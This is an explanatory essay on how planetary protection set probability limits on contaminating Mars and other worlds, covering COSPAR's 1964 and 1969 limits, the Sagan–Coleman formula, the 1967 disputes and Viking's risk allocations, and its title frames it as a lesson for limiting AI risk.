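# Numerical contamination limits in planetary protection, and what they show about setting probability limits for AI

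## What planetary protection limits, and why it uses probabilities

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping life from Earth off other worlds where scientists hope to look for life, and keeping anything that lives on those worlds out of Earth's environment. It began in the 1950s with the first plans for spaceflight. Since 1964, the bodies responsible for it have written many of its rules as limits on the probability of an unwanted event, such as one in a thousand, one in ten thousand or one in a million. Nobody has ever observed these events. No spacecraft is known to have started a colony of bacteria on Mars, and no laboratory has ever held a Martian organism that could escape. People have therefore spent decades setting, disputing and designing to limits on harms without precedent, and their experience is relevant to recent proposals to limit the risks of advanced AI in the same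 way.

### Contamination in two directions

Forward contamination means carrying living organisms from Earth to another world. The concern is mainly that this would harm science. An instrument looking for life on Mars might detect a bacterium that travelled on an earlier lander, or on the instrument itself, and investigators would have to work out which planet it came from. If the bacterium had multiplied and spread, they might never be able to tell. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer 2011), a history of NASA's planetary protection work, recounts that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who raised the alarm in the 1950s, feared that terrestrial bacteria would overgrow Mars and destroy the chance to study whatever had been there before. Perry Stabekis, who worked for every one of NASA's planetary protection officers, summed up the policy's purpose to Meltzer as "Planets for the sake of science."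 Some people, including Carl Sagan, have argued for protecting Martian microbes for their own sake, but official policy does not rest on that argument.

Because the aim is to protect an investigation, the protection has a time limit, which specialists call the period of biological exploration. In the 1960s they set it at 20 years, expecting about a hundred missions to visit each target in that time. Missions flew less often than expected, and the period grew. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international scientific body that issues planetary protection policy, now uses 50 years from launch for Mars. For icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa, its current *Policy on Planetary Protection* (COSPAR, 2026) uses 1,000 years, counted from the beginning of this century.

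In these calculations, a planet is "contaminated" only if organisms from Earth arrive there and reproduce. A bacterium lying dormant in Martian dust does not count, but it could still cause a false reading if an instrument scooped it up. Missions that carry life-detection experiments must therefore meet stricter cleanliness rules, regardless of the chance of growth.

Back contamination means bringing organisms from another world into Earth's environment. The harm would fall on people, crops and ecosystems, and might be impossible to undo. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo lunar missions, a group of scientists warned in the early 1960s that destructive alien organisms in Earth's biosphere "could be a disaster", though they conceded that scientists disagreed about whether extraterrestrial life exists. They urged NASA to minimize the risk, but their warning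 had little effect on the agency's plans at the time.

The case for worry rests on analogies with life on Earth. In the foreword to Meltzer's book, Cassie Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, cites the fleas that brought the Black Death to Europe, the epidemics that followed Columbus to the Americas, and invasive species such as the zebra mussel. The comparison is loose, since these organisms share an ancestry with the life they damaged and a Martian organism might not. The microbiologist Abigail Salyers, whose articles Meltzer discusses, thought that a microbe from a planet without humans could certainly cause serious infections in people, but one adapted to the cold of Mars would probably do badly at body temperature. John Rummel, who had earlier held Conley's post, wrote in the preface that "We really have no data to address these questions."

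### Who sets the rules

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states exploring other celestial bodies to avoid harmfully contaminating them or causing adverse changes in Earth's environment by bringing back extraterrestrial matter. It sets no numerical limit, does not define "harmful", and leaves states to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary.

The numbers come from scientists and space agencies. Concern about contamination predates both the treaty and the first satellite. The International Astronautical Federation tried to coordinate efforts against it in 1956, according to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017). In 1958 the international council of scientific unions founded COSPAR, which has issued planetary protection guidance since 1964. COSPAR describes its policy as a voluntary, non-binding standard. Yet every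 spacefaring nation has declared that it will comply, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), and states have used the guidance for five decades to meet their treaty obligation. NASA also requires foreign agencies that use its equipment to follow the guidance.

NASA's science and policy, in turn, were the basis for practically all of COSPAR's substantive guidelines up to 2018. Usually NASA adopted a rule and COSPAR took it up a year or two later, so a limit that looks like international scientific consensus may have started as one agency's working figure. The agencies then turn COSPAR's guidance into requirements for particular missions, and sometimes add numbers of their own.

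### Why a number was wanted at all

NASA began without a numerical limit. In October 1959 Abe Silverstein, its director of space flight programs, ordered engineers to sterilise any payload that might strike a celestial body. Taken literally, this meant killing or removing every microorganism, which, according to Meltzer, the agency quickly found prohibitively difficult. Conditions harsh enough to kill everything would also damage sensitive equipment and might make the mission fail. Even hospital procedures leave some living material behind. Engineers also couldn't have proved that a payload was sterile, because a swab that grows nothing in a dish shows only that it picked up nothing able to grow in that dish.

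The only sure way to avoid contaminating a planet is not to send spacecraft there. An international committee of scientists accepted this in 1958 and 1959, but also accepted that nations with rockets would go anyway, on their own schedules. Since the risk of contamination could not be zero, someone had to decide how much risk was tolerable.

Heat sterilisation also leads to probabilities, because heat kills a roughly constant fraction of bacterial spores in each interval of time, so the expected number of survivors never reaches zero. The time needed for each tenfold drop is called the D-value. If a lander carries 100,000 spores, engineers can expect one survivor after five D-values. After nine, they can expect 0.0001 of a survivor, which means a chance of about one in ten thousand that a single spore is still alive. With a limit of one in ten thousand, engineers know when they can stop heating,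 which they would not know if the lander only had to be "as clean as possible".

Each extra D-value adds hours of heating, so it matters where the heating stops. In tests that Meltzer reports, spores sealed inside plastics had D-values of 210 to 300 minutes at 125°C, compared with 10 to 30 minutes on bare metal. Estimates of the number of organisms in a landing capsule of the type NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion, a difference of four tenfold reductions. At 300 minutes per reduction, that difference amounts to 20 hours of heating, close to the uncertainty of more than 20 hours that Meltzer gives.

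A numerical limit also lets designers trade one precaution for another. A spacecraft that will only fly past a planet can meet the limit without heat sterilization if it is aimed wide enough to miss the planet even if controllers lose it. L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who worked on acceptable risks for NASA in the early 1960s, applied the same reasoning to Venus. He wanted the chance of contaminating the planet to stay below one in ten thousand, and he estimated the chance that a microbe would find conditions for growth there at about one in a thousand. He divided the first figure by the second and concluded that a mission could run a one in ten chance of releasing living organisms into the upper atmosphere. This makes the engineering much easier, but it depends on Jaffe's estimate of the chance of growth, which nobody had measured.

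### What the estimate is made of

Estimates of contamination combine two kinds of probability. An observed frequency is the share of repeated trials in which something happened, such as the share of spores that survived an hour at 125°C. A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief given the evidence, and it can apply to an event that has never occurred and may have only one chance to occur.

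The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) sets out the calculation as a product of factors:

Pc = N₀ × R × Pₛ × Pᵢ × Pᵣ × Pg

Pc is the probability of contamination. N₀ is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and R is the fraction that survives it. Pₛ is the chance that an organism survives the flight and entry, Pᵢ is the chance that the spacecraft hits the surface, and Pᵣ is the chance that the organism gets out of the hardware. Pg, the probability of growth, is the chance that an organism released on the planet multiplies there. The formula holds as long as Pc is much smaller than one.

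The evidence for these factors gets weaker from left to right. N₀ is measured, though only by proxy. Technicians swab the hardware and count what grows, but the standard test records only organisms that survive a heat shock and then grow within three days in a dish, and culture methods can miss as many as 99 percent of the microbes in a population. Laboratory kill rates provide evidence for R. To study survival in flight, NASA put spores in vacuum chambers. Its researchers also loaded rocket engines with known quantities of bacteria, fired them, and searched the exhaust for survivors. The National Research Council thought that reasonably robust models of survival in flight were possible, given better data on organisms that tolerate heat and radiation. Records of crashes can inform Pᵢ, and engineering models can supply Pᵣ.

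The council found "little scientific basis" for Pg, the probability that a microbe released on Mars will grow. Published estimates of it differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. Suppose a lander is allowed a one in ten thousand chance of contaminating Mars, and engineers cautiously treat survival, impact and release as certain. Jaffe judged that a microbe released on Mars would be almost certain to grow. If Pg is set at 1, engineers must sterilise the lander until there is only a one in ten thousand chance that a single organism remains. In 1978 a National Research Council committee, with some reluctance, recommended a value below one in ten billion for the Martian surface away from the poles. At one in ten billion, the same limit allows a million living organisms aboard. The tolerance and the evidence about the hardware are the same in both cases, but the difference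 in opinion about Mars changes the requirement from near-perfect sterility to almost no treatment.

A probability calculated by multiplying several factors is only as well founded as the weakest of them. Multiplying a careful spore count by an expert's guess gives a subjective probability, even if all the other factors are frequencies, and there will never be enough missions to Mars to check it against experience.

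The risk from back contamination is harder to estimate. Engineers can test seals, parachutes and containers to work out how likely a capsule is to leak, but they can't test what an escaped organism would do because they don't have one. The main numerical limit for back contamination therefore applies only to the escape of a particle.

A rule that Pc must not exceed one in a thousand is a decision about how much risk to accept. Data on spores or Martian soil could show that engineers' estimate of Pc is mistaken, but no amount of data could show that the limit is correct.

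### The numbers, and what each one counts

The figures in this history look alike but measure different things. In 1964 COSPAR accepted limits that allowed a chance of up to one in ten thousand that a spacecraft meant to land carried a single living organism, and up to three in a hundred thousand that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter struck the planet by accident. In 1969 it adopted a limit of one in a thousand on the chance that a planet is contaminated at any time during the period of biological exploration. In 1984 it made mission categories its guiding criterion instead, but its 2026 policy keeps one in a thousand as the default where no other figure applies.

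For Mars landers, the policy now limits the number of bacterial spores instead of a calculated probability. The whole spacecraft may carry at most 500,000 spores, with at most 300,000 of them on its surfaces. For icy worlds, the policy limits the chance that a living organism from Earth enters any region warmer than −28°C within the 1,000 years to at most one in ten thousand. It uses −28°C because no known organism from Earth can replicate below that temperature.

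COSPAR's policy requires samples returned from Mars to be contained or sterilised, but sets no probability limit. The one-in-a-million limit comes from a 2019 European engineering standard, which COSPAR (2026) reproduces in slides on a sample-return study. It applies to the chance that a single unsterilised Martian particle, 0.01 micrometres or more across, escapes into Earth's environment within 100 years after launch from Mars.

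### A limit for a planet and a limit for a mission

The limit of one in a thousand was a total for a planet, covering every mission by every nation over the whole period of exploration, though readers often take it as the limit for each spacecraft. COSPAR divided it into allocations: 4.4 in ten thousand for the United States, the same for the Soviet Union, and 1.2 in ten thousand for all other countries together. A single American lander with a risk of one in a thousand would have used more than twice the American allocation. NASA's planetary quarantine officer split that allocation among missions, according to their type and the number of similar flights expected. The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, each started with 7.2 in a hundred thousand, or about one in 14,000.

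The symbol Pc added to the confusion because it was used both for a single mission and for all missions together. A 1967 forecast quoted by the National Research Council expected 64 flights toward Mars by 2000. If each had carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of contaminating the planet, the chance that at least one would do so would have been about 6 percent. The change from one in ten thousand in 1964 to one in a thousand in 1969 was not simply a tenfold relaxation, because the two limits covered different risks. The 1964 limit applied to the presence of an organism on board one spacecraft, while the 1969 limit applied to organisms reaching a planet and multiplying there, counted across all the spacecraft sent to it.

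The present limit for icy worlds applies to each mission separately. Planners must show that a mission's chance of causing contamination is below one in ten thousand over the full 1,000 years, so the total risk to a moon rises with the number of missions that visit it.

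## The Sagan–Coleman formula and the first limits of 1964

Anyone who limits the total risk of contaminating a planet has to decide how much of that risk each spacecraft may contribute. Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman wrote a paper calculating this for Mars. COSPAR's experts discussed it in Florence in May 1964, and the magazine *Astronautics and Aeronautics* printed it a year later. Coleman and Sagan (1966) revised it slightly in *Decontamination standards for Martian exploration programs*. Lawrence Hall, who had run NASA's quarantine programme since 1963, credited the two in *Planetary Quarantine* with the first mathematical formulation of contamination probabilities. His office used models that extended theirs.

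### How clean each lander must be

Sagan and Coleman assumed that biologists would want to complete a certain number of experiments on Mars. They asked how clean each lander must be for Mars to have a 0.999 chance of staying uncontaminated until the last experiment was done. They counted successful experiments because a lander that breaks down adds to the risk without bringing the programme closer to its end.

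The values below come from *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which its author, working under a NASA contract, presented to the agency's bioscience subcommittee in December 1965. Sagan and Coleman wrote the probability of growth as Pₘ, but this section uses Pg.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that Mars stays uncontaminated until the programme is finished | 0.999 |
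| N | Successful experiments wanted | 1,200 |
| k | Experiments on an average lander | 20 |
| Pₑ × Pₗ | Chance that an experiment works as designed, times the chance that conditions on Mars suit it | 0.1 |
| Pₜ | Chance that the lander works after touching down | 0.9 |
| σ | Chance that one lander puts a living organism on the surface | to be found |
| Pg | Chance that this organism survives, grows and spreads | 0.01 |
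| n | Flybys and orbiters | 30 |
| Pᵢ | Chance that one flyby or orbiter hits Mars by accident | to be found |

An average lander produces 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 successful experiments. The programme therefore needs L = 1,200 / 1.8, or about 667 landings.

Each landing leaves Mars clean with probability 1 − σPg, and each flyby or orbiter leaves it clean with probability 1 − Pᵢ. Sagan and Coleman left the growth factor out of the second term, in effect treating an accidental impact as certain contamination, because nobody sterilises flybys and orbiters and a crash would scatter a great many organisms. If a thousand organisms got out, each with an independent 1 percent chance of growing, the chance that none grew would be about one in 23,000.

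If the flights are independent of one another, an assumption that critics later attacked, the chances multiply:

p = (1 − σPg)ᴸ × (1 − Pᵢ)ⁿ

For a small number x, the natural logarithm of 1 − x is very nearly −x. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore turns the product into a sum:

LσPg + nPᵢ ≈ ln(1/p) ≈ 1 − p = 0.001

The formula limits the sum of two products to about 0.001. The first is the number of landers times the organisms released per lander times the chance of growth. The second is the number of flybys and orbiters times the chance of accidental impact.

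This is one equation with two unknowns, so somebody has to choose how to divide the risk between landers and the other craft. Sagan and Coleman gave half to each. For landers, σ can then be at most 0.0005 / (667 × 0.01), which is 0.000075, or about one in 13,000. For flybys and orbiters, Pᵢ can be at most 0.0005 / 30, which is 0.000017, or one in 60,000.

Sagan and Coleman's own paper gave looser limits of about 2 in 10,000 for landers and 4 in 100,000 for accidental impacts. The *Critique* traced most of the difference to their use of base-10 logarithms in a formula that uses natural logarithms. Before rounding, both published values are too high by a factor of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Simply putting a base-10 logarithm into the formula would have made the limits stricter by that factor, so they probably made the mistake when converting between the two bases.

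The error affects the limit less than the choice of inputs does. The permitted σ is proportional to 1 − p and inversely proportional to the number of landings and to Pg. If Pg is close to 1, as Jaffe estimated, the limit for a lander falls below one in a million. Accepting a 0.99 chance of keeping Mars clean, instead of 0.999, raises the limit tenfold.

### What the Florence group did

NASA was using the figure of one in ten thousand before anyone derived it from a formula. According to Meltzer, participants at a NASA conference on spacecraft sterilisation adopted it on 9 July 1962 as a desirable goal for planetary flights. Jaffe had circulated a report there estimating that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a surviving microbe to one in ten thousand, but no lower. For landers, then, the number began as an estimate of what engineers could achieve. In the same year the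 Space Science Board, which advised NASA from within the National Academy of Sciences, recommended one in ten thousand as the limit on the probability that an unsterilised flyby spacecraft would hit its target.

The Florence study group had nine members, from the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Belgium, Britain and Sweden. According to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), each member present gave a best estimate for every parameter in the formula, and the group derived the resulting values of σ. After further discussion, it settled on one in ten thousand. The one Soviet member, the microbiologist A. A. Imshenetsky, was ill and gave no estimates.

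Sagan and his co-authors called the result the best opinion of the group. It was a considered opinion, but it averaged beliefs about a planet that no spacecraft had yet photographed from close by. The members could have defended limits a hundred times higher or lower by choosing different inputs, yet they arrived at the figure that had been NASA's goal for two years. Hall was one of them and would have known that goal. We can't infer from his presence how the others reasoned, and Sagan and colleagues did not mention the 1962 figure in their account of the meeting. Still, when experts discuss uncertain inputs until they agree, a familiar and achievable output is likely to influence the discussion.

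COSPAR's executive council accepted the group's report, and the report's two limits became part of Resolution 26. The probability of a viable organism aboard a lander or atmospheric probe had to be less than 1 in 10,000, and the probability of an accidental impact by an unsterilised flyby or orbiter could be at most 3 in 100,000. The second limit applied until the end of the first phase of exploration by landers, which the study group assumed would last about ten years.

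The 1964 resolution, as quoted in the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, limits single spacecraft but omits the total for Mars from which those limits followed, one in a thousand. That total appears in the formula as 1 − p, and COSPAR did not adopt it explicitly until 1969. Hall nevertheless dated it to the 1964 resolution, perhaps because he had sat in the group and knew what its members were assuming.

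COSPAR also changed what the lander limit counted. In the formula, σ refers to organisms that reach the Martian surface. Resolution 26 refers to organisms aboard the lander, including any sealed inside a solid block of plastic that may never break open. The *Critique* connected the two with a release probability, Pᵣ:

σ = (chance of an organism aboard) × Pᵣ

The two limits are the same only if every organism aboard eventually escapes. Sagan and colleagues explained that nobody knew how much of a lander would break up or wear away over several decades, and that this ignorance had influenced the group. If only one organism in a hundred escapes, the COSPAR limit is a hundred times stricter than the formula requires.

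### 555 landers in ten years

The *Critique* used the formula in reverse, taking COSPAR's two limits as given and working out how large a programme they would suit. It kept the total risk of 0.001, divided equally between landers and other spacecraft, and the growth probability of 0.01. Landers are therefore allowed a risk of 0.0005, and each landing adds 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which allows 500 landings. If nine launches in ten succeed in landing, that means about 555 launches. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 3 in 100,000 on accidental impacts suits only about 17 flybys and orbiters.

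Launch opportunities for Mars come roughly every two years, so 555 launches in a decade would have meant more than a hundred landers at each opportunity. Sagan and Coleman's own inputs imply even more launches, about 740 for 667 successful landings. The two halves of the calculation are also inconsistent. In the 1960s plans, each lander travelled to Mars on an unsterilised carrier craft that could also hit the planet, so the number of landers and the number of other craft should be similar. P. M. Sprey, an engineer at Grumman, had done similar calculations.

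The *Critique* then assumed 30 landers and 30 flybys or orbiters, with every landing successful. The permitted chance of an organism aboard a lander becomes 0.0005 / (30 × 0.01), or about 0.0017, which its author rounded to 0.002. The permitted chance of accidental impact becomes 0.000017. Under this realistic forecast, COSPAR's limit on landers would be about seventeen times looser and its limit on accidental impacts nearly twice as strict.

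| Assumptions | Landings | Limit for each lander | Limit on accidental impact for each flyby or orbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Coleman, as published | 667 | 2 in 10,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| The same inputs, logarithm corrected | 667 | 0.75 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| COSPAR, 1964 | 500, by implication | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 60 landers, 30 other craft | 60 | 8 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 100,000 |
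| 30 landers, 30 other craft | 30 | 17 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 100,000 |

The table includes a row for 60 landers because Sagan and Coleman seem to have had that number in mind. The National Academies quote their programme as 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 experiments. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, likewise gave "as many as 60 missions" as one of the standard's two premises. Sixty landers with 20 experiments each carry 1,200 experiments, but all of these would have to succeed. At the success rates in Sagan and Coleman's formula, fewer than one in ten would, so the formula required a fleet eleven times as large, which no one had planned.

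The figure of 555 is less secure as a criticism of COSPAR than of Sagan and Coleman. The *Critique* found no statement of the values the Florence group used, and inferred from the similar results that they were about the same. Sagan and colleagues later wrote that some of the values were different. If the group had put the growth probability at 0.1, for instance, one in ten thousand would correspond to about 55 launches, which is close to what people expected at the time.

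In any case, the author did not want COSPAR to replace its number with 0.002. His main complaint was that a limit on the chance of an organism aboard has little practical value unless it comes with a way to carry it out. Nobody can observe that chance. Engineers calculate it from the initial number of organisms N₀, the heating time t and the D-value:

chance of an organism aboard = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

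They have to estimate N₀ and D, and can simply specify only t. The *Critique* doubted that careful counting of microbes on the hardware was worth the trouble, since N₀ is one factor in a product whose other factors are rough guesses. It proposed assuming the worst instead. Suppose a 2,000-pound lander consists entirely of garden soil, with about 2 million spores per gram, or roughly 2 trillion in all. With 30 landers and a growth probability of 0.01, fifteen D-values of heating bring the lander within the limit, and engineers can assemble it without special clean rooms or spore counts.

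For a lander with 100,000 spores, about eight D-values would be enough. The soil assumption therefore requires seven more tenfold reductions. At the slowest rate Meltzer reports for spores sealed in plastic, 300 minutes per reduction, they would add about 35 hours in the oven. Whether the extra heating would be worthwhile depends on how well the electronics withstand it. NASA continued to count spores instead of relying on the soil assumption.

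The *Critique* also pointed out that Pg and D depend on each other. In the laboratory, a spore counts as surviving heating if it later grows in a rich nutrient broth. Multiplying the number of such survivors by Pg makes sense only if Pg is the chance that a heat-damaged spore finds something equally nourishing on Mars. People who guessed 0.01 for Pg while imagining a healthy bacterium were estimating a different probability.

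COSPAR relaxed the lander limit within a few years. Sagan and colleagues reported the change to one in a thousand in 1967, and Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, gave the same value as the international standard in 1969, although Levinthal and his co-authors were still working with one in ten thousand in 1968. The limit applied to the probability of an organism being aboard a single lander. With a growth probability of 0.01, a lander that just met the relaxed limit would use up only a hundredth of the total risk allowed for the planet, which was also one in a thousand. Landers' half of that total was therefore enough for 50 landings, which suited the sort of programme planners were discussing.

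### The dispute of 1967

In March 1967 *Science* printed two consecutive articles that called for looser rules. Horowitz, Sharp and Davies (1967), in *Planetary Contamination I*, argued for easing the quarantine because Mars had proved more hostile than scientists had supposed. The American probe Mariner 4 had flown past the planet in 1965 and sent back pictures of craters. They judged that microbes sealed inside solid components had very little chance of getting out, and that any that did were unlikely to reproduce, so both Pᵣ and Pg in the formula were close to zero. Sterilising the outside of a lander would then be enough, and engineers could stop baking its electronics.

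Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg replied in June that each of the probabilities was uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more. Horowitz and colleagues had relied partly on wind calculations to judge whether a lander would release microbes. These put the strongest Martian winds at 80 to 160 kilometres an hour and the wind needed to move a grain of sand at 145 to 250, so they argued that wind would probably not wear a lander away. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg answered that both calculations were too rough to tell the two ranges apart, and that astronomers often saw yellow clouds on Mars that looked like blown dust.

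Landers could also crash. For the first missions, Sagan and colleagues thought the chance of this was probably at least one in ten, and they considered a one in a hundred chance of a very high-speed impact not unreasonable. Missile tests had shown that even at 0.6 kilometres a second, much of the vehicle's mass ends up outside the crater, and microbes survive the bursting of germ-warfare shells. A lander that came down safely would heat and cool through a range of 100 degrees some 14,000 times in a few decades, and nobody had tested a spacecraft for that.

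The disagreement about growth was over water. Average conditions on Mars rule out liquid water, and Horowitz and his co-authors thought the planet was geologically dead. Sagan and his colleagues listed possible exceptions, such as salty pools, ground warmed from below, and soil where frost melts for a few minutes each morning. Experiments had shown that many microbes can grow with 15 minutes of liquid water a day. Biologists would also send landers to the wettest and warmest sites they could find, so the chance of growth at an average spot was the wrong number to use, and Sagan's group suspected that a growth probability of 0.01 was too low. A letter to *Science* that August, *Contamination of Planets* (1967), also focused mainly on the growth probability. Later committees put the growth probability far below 0.01.

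Neither side could measure the quantities in dispute. Sagan and colleagues argued that where opinions legitimately differ, "the burden of proof must fall on those advocating a relaxation of standards." They pointed out that in less than ten years, a single microbe dividing only once a month would, if nothing else limited its growth, make microbes as dense in Martian soil as they are in Earth's. Being too permissive could do enormous and permanent harm, whereas excessive caution takes extra money and time. They also objected to treating a risk of one in a hundred as zero when so much was at stake.

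The rule tells people what to do when they lack evidence, but it also gives the number already in force an advantage that its origin may not justify. The Florence group had based its figure of one in ten thousand on guesses, and opponents now had to disprove those guesses with data that only landers could collect. Sagan and colleagues were open about how rough the starting figures were, suggesting that even the target of a 0.999 chance of keeping Mars clean, a value judgment, was uncertain by "say, a factor of 100". If 1 − p could be off by that factor in either direction, the tolerable risk could be anywhere from one in ten to one in 100,000.

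### What the other side had already done

In the companion article in *Science*, "Planetary Contamination II", Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967) turned from biology to Soviet missions. The Soviet Union was also sending spacecraft to Mars and Venus, and little was known in the West about how it sterilised them. Its probe Zond 2 might already have hit Mars. No American precaution could reduce the chance of contamination below what Soviet flights had made it, so the United States could only avoid adding much. They compared the problem to radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, where one country's policy has to reflect what others do. They proposed that COSPAR estimate the number of organisms delivered by past and future Soviet craft, and that the American contribution be limited to a fixed fraction of that number. If the Soviets would not supply details, they thought the United States should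 allow its engineers more freedom and accept sterilisation by gas instead of heat where necessary.

Sagan and colleagues first noted that the two articles weaken each other's case. If microbes can't get out of a spacecraft or grow on Mars, then Zond 2 did no harm and is no reason to relax precautions. They then compared Mars to a forest in a dry season. If the person ahead throws a lit match into the forest, the match may go out, but that doesn't justify the people behind throwing more, especially while they are looking for the driest spots.

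Their more exact answer was that the chance of Soviet contamination reduces the value of American precautions only in proportion to that chance. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Soviet craft have already contaminated Mars. In that case American precautions are wasted. In the other 90 percent of cases they are worth as much as ever, because one new colony of bacteria would still contaminate a clean planet. The precautions have therefore lost a tenth of their value, and a government that wanted to keep cost in line with benefit could cut its effort by about that much. Setting the American limit at a share of the Soviet microbe count would allow far more microbes, and would be right only if the harm grew in proportion to the number of organisms delivered, as it roughly does with fallout.

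Murray and his co-authors had a stronger argument when they said that a limit shared by several countries means little if one of them keeps its methods secret. Sagan and colleagues instead saw this secrecy as a reason for the United States to share its sterilisation techniques. They suggested that sending heat-resistant batteries to the Soviet Union would be better for Mars than sending microbes there. They also expected a strict American programme to make Soviet scientists more careful.

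### The cost of waiting

The formula contains no term for the cost of sterilisation. Levinthal and colleagues admitted in 1968 that earlier work had said little explicitly about the values behind the standard. They wrote that the standard rested on the premise that finding and studying life was the overriding purpose of going to Mars. Someone who hoped to plant crops there might want stricter rules, since even dormant spores could later compete with the plants. They called a decision "essentially a wager" and wanted NASA to treat quarantine as part of a full decision analysis that used probabilities as degrees of belief and gave each outcome an explicit value.

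Such an analysis would take years and might need data from Mars itself. Until it was done, they recommended keeping standards at least as strict as COSPAR's and sending flybys and orbiters first. Mariner 4 had shown that a useful mission could meet the limit of 3 in 100,000 on accidental impact, a risk that engineers can calculate fairly well from trajectories. Pictures from orbit would improve the estimates behind the rules for landers.

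Steg and Cornell, of Florida State University, attempted a small version of the calculation in 1969. They assumed that astronauts carrying their own bacteria would go to Mars on a date set by politics, so any delay in the robotic programme would cut missions from its end. They gave the data from all 30 planned landers a total value of 100 and contamination a loss of 100, kept Sagan and Coleman's growth probability of 0.01, and assumed that any contamination would ruin all later results.

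If every mission's data are equally valuable and there is no delay, the expected loss is 19.04 when the chance of an organism aboard is one in a thousand, and 19.00 when it is one in ten thousand. Almost all of the loss in both cases comes from landers that crash or fail to return data. The tenfold improvement in cleanliness reduces the expected loss by 0.04, but if achieving it delays the programme by one mission, the expected loss rises to 21.70. The delay would be worthwhile only if the loss from contaminating Mars were at least about 9,900, or 99 times the value of everything the landers could discover.

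Steg and Cornell concluded that a limit of one in a hundred should suffice on these assumptions, and that the existing standard gave too little weight to lost data. When they raised the penalty for contamination from 100 to 1,000, the limit for going ahead without delay became about ten times stricter. They chose that penalty, and their answer depends on it, much as Sagan and Coleman's answer depends on their choice of 0.999.

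## Viking and the limit of one in a thousand for each planet

The 1964 limits applied to individual spacecraft. In May 1966 COSPAR's subcommittee on planetary quarantine recommended a limit of one in a thousand on the total risk of contaminating a planet, counting all missions during the period of biological exploration.

Sources date this limit to 1966, 1967 or 1969 because it took effect in stages. Meltzer dates the recommendation to May 1966 and the directive that made it NASA policy to 6 September 1967. COSPAR adopted the figure in 1969, but people had treated it as settled well before then. *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (Harrison and North, 1973) calls the 1966 text a resolution, and *Potential Effects of Recent Findings on Spacecraft Sterilization Requirements* (Schalkowsky, Hall and Kline) cites a 1966 COSPAR bulletin for "a value agreed upon".

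### Dividing the total

Until 1966, COSPAR set the permitted probabilities of contamination for missions. Under the new limit, each government decided how to divide its country's share of the total among its missions. The United States' share was 4.4 in 10,000.

A mission's share of the limit depends on a forecast of how many others will fly. Schalkowsky and colleagues made the simplest assumption, 100 flights with equal shares, which allows each flight a 1 in 100,000 chance of contaminating the planet. NASA's planetary quarantine officer gave landers larger shares than orbiters and flybys. A contractor, Exotech Systems, tracked for him how much of the allowed risk past missions had used and planned missions would need.

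NASA later raised each of the two Viking missions' shares from 7.2 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had gone well. Presumably, once a probe has flown past the planet without hitting it, some of the risk set aside for it can be reassigned. Together, the two Vikings then accounted for 45 percent of the American share for the whole period of exploration.

Engineers divided each mission's share again, among the ways in which it might go wrong. Chamberlain (1967), in *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, drew up such a division for a Mars mission that NASA planned for 1973 and never flew. (It has no connection with the later Voyager probes to the outer planets.) His diagrams branch from the whole mission into the launch rocket and two planetary vehicles. From there they branch into a rocket stage that drifts into Mars, contaminated gas from the steering jets,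 an orbiter that meteorites smash to pieces, a puncture in the cover around the lander, and dozens of others. Each box has room for the probability allocated to that failure and for the engineers' estimate of it. If the failures are independent and all very unlikely, their probabilities simply add up:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ Q

Here Q is the mission's share of the planet's contamination limit. Viking's planners considered three main routes of contamination: large unsterilised parts that hit Mars by accident, microbes knocked off the spacecraft in flight, and microbes on the lander.

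Chamberlain did not think such a model could prove that a mission met its limit, because tests to establish such small probabilities with reasonable confidence would be "hopelessly long and costly". He also conceded that the chance of having overlooked an important kind of failure might be greater than the model's tiny allowance for unforeseen failures. He defended the exercise as a rational attempt to meet the requirement as far as possible. It does make engineers look for ways a mission could contaminate a planet, which is useful even if the total at the top of the diagram is wrong.

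### From 300,000 spores to 30

Planners set the hardware requirement by dividing the mission's share by the probability of growth, as Jaffe had done for Venus. The result is the average number of living organisms the lander may release.

| Calculation | Share for one mission | Probability of growth | Organisms it may release, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schalkowsky and colleagues, 1969 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
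| Viking, after the increase | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

The permitted release was ten thousand times higher for Viking because its share was ten times larger and the assumed probability of growth was a thousand times lower. Scientists had learned more about Mars in the meantime, but nobody had tested whether a microbe could grow there. A 1970 study for the Space Science Board listed what a hardy microbe would need at nearly the same time and place, including water, nutrients, at least half an hour above freezing during the Martian day, and shelter from ultraviolet light. It estimated the chance of growth at 3 in a billion. After consulting the board, NASA adopted a more cautious figure for Viking of one in a million, more than 300 times the study's estimate.

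Technicians used cotton swabs to estimate the number of microbes. For each count, they took at least 250 samples from the surfaces of a lander capsule, normally of four square inches each, which covered about two thirds of a square metre. They repeated the count at several stages of assembly. They took at least 25 more samples from surfaces that were about to be pressed together. They did not try to count microbes inside sealed components, and relied on heating every component separately before assembly.

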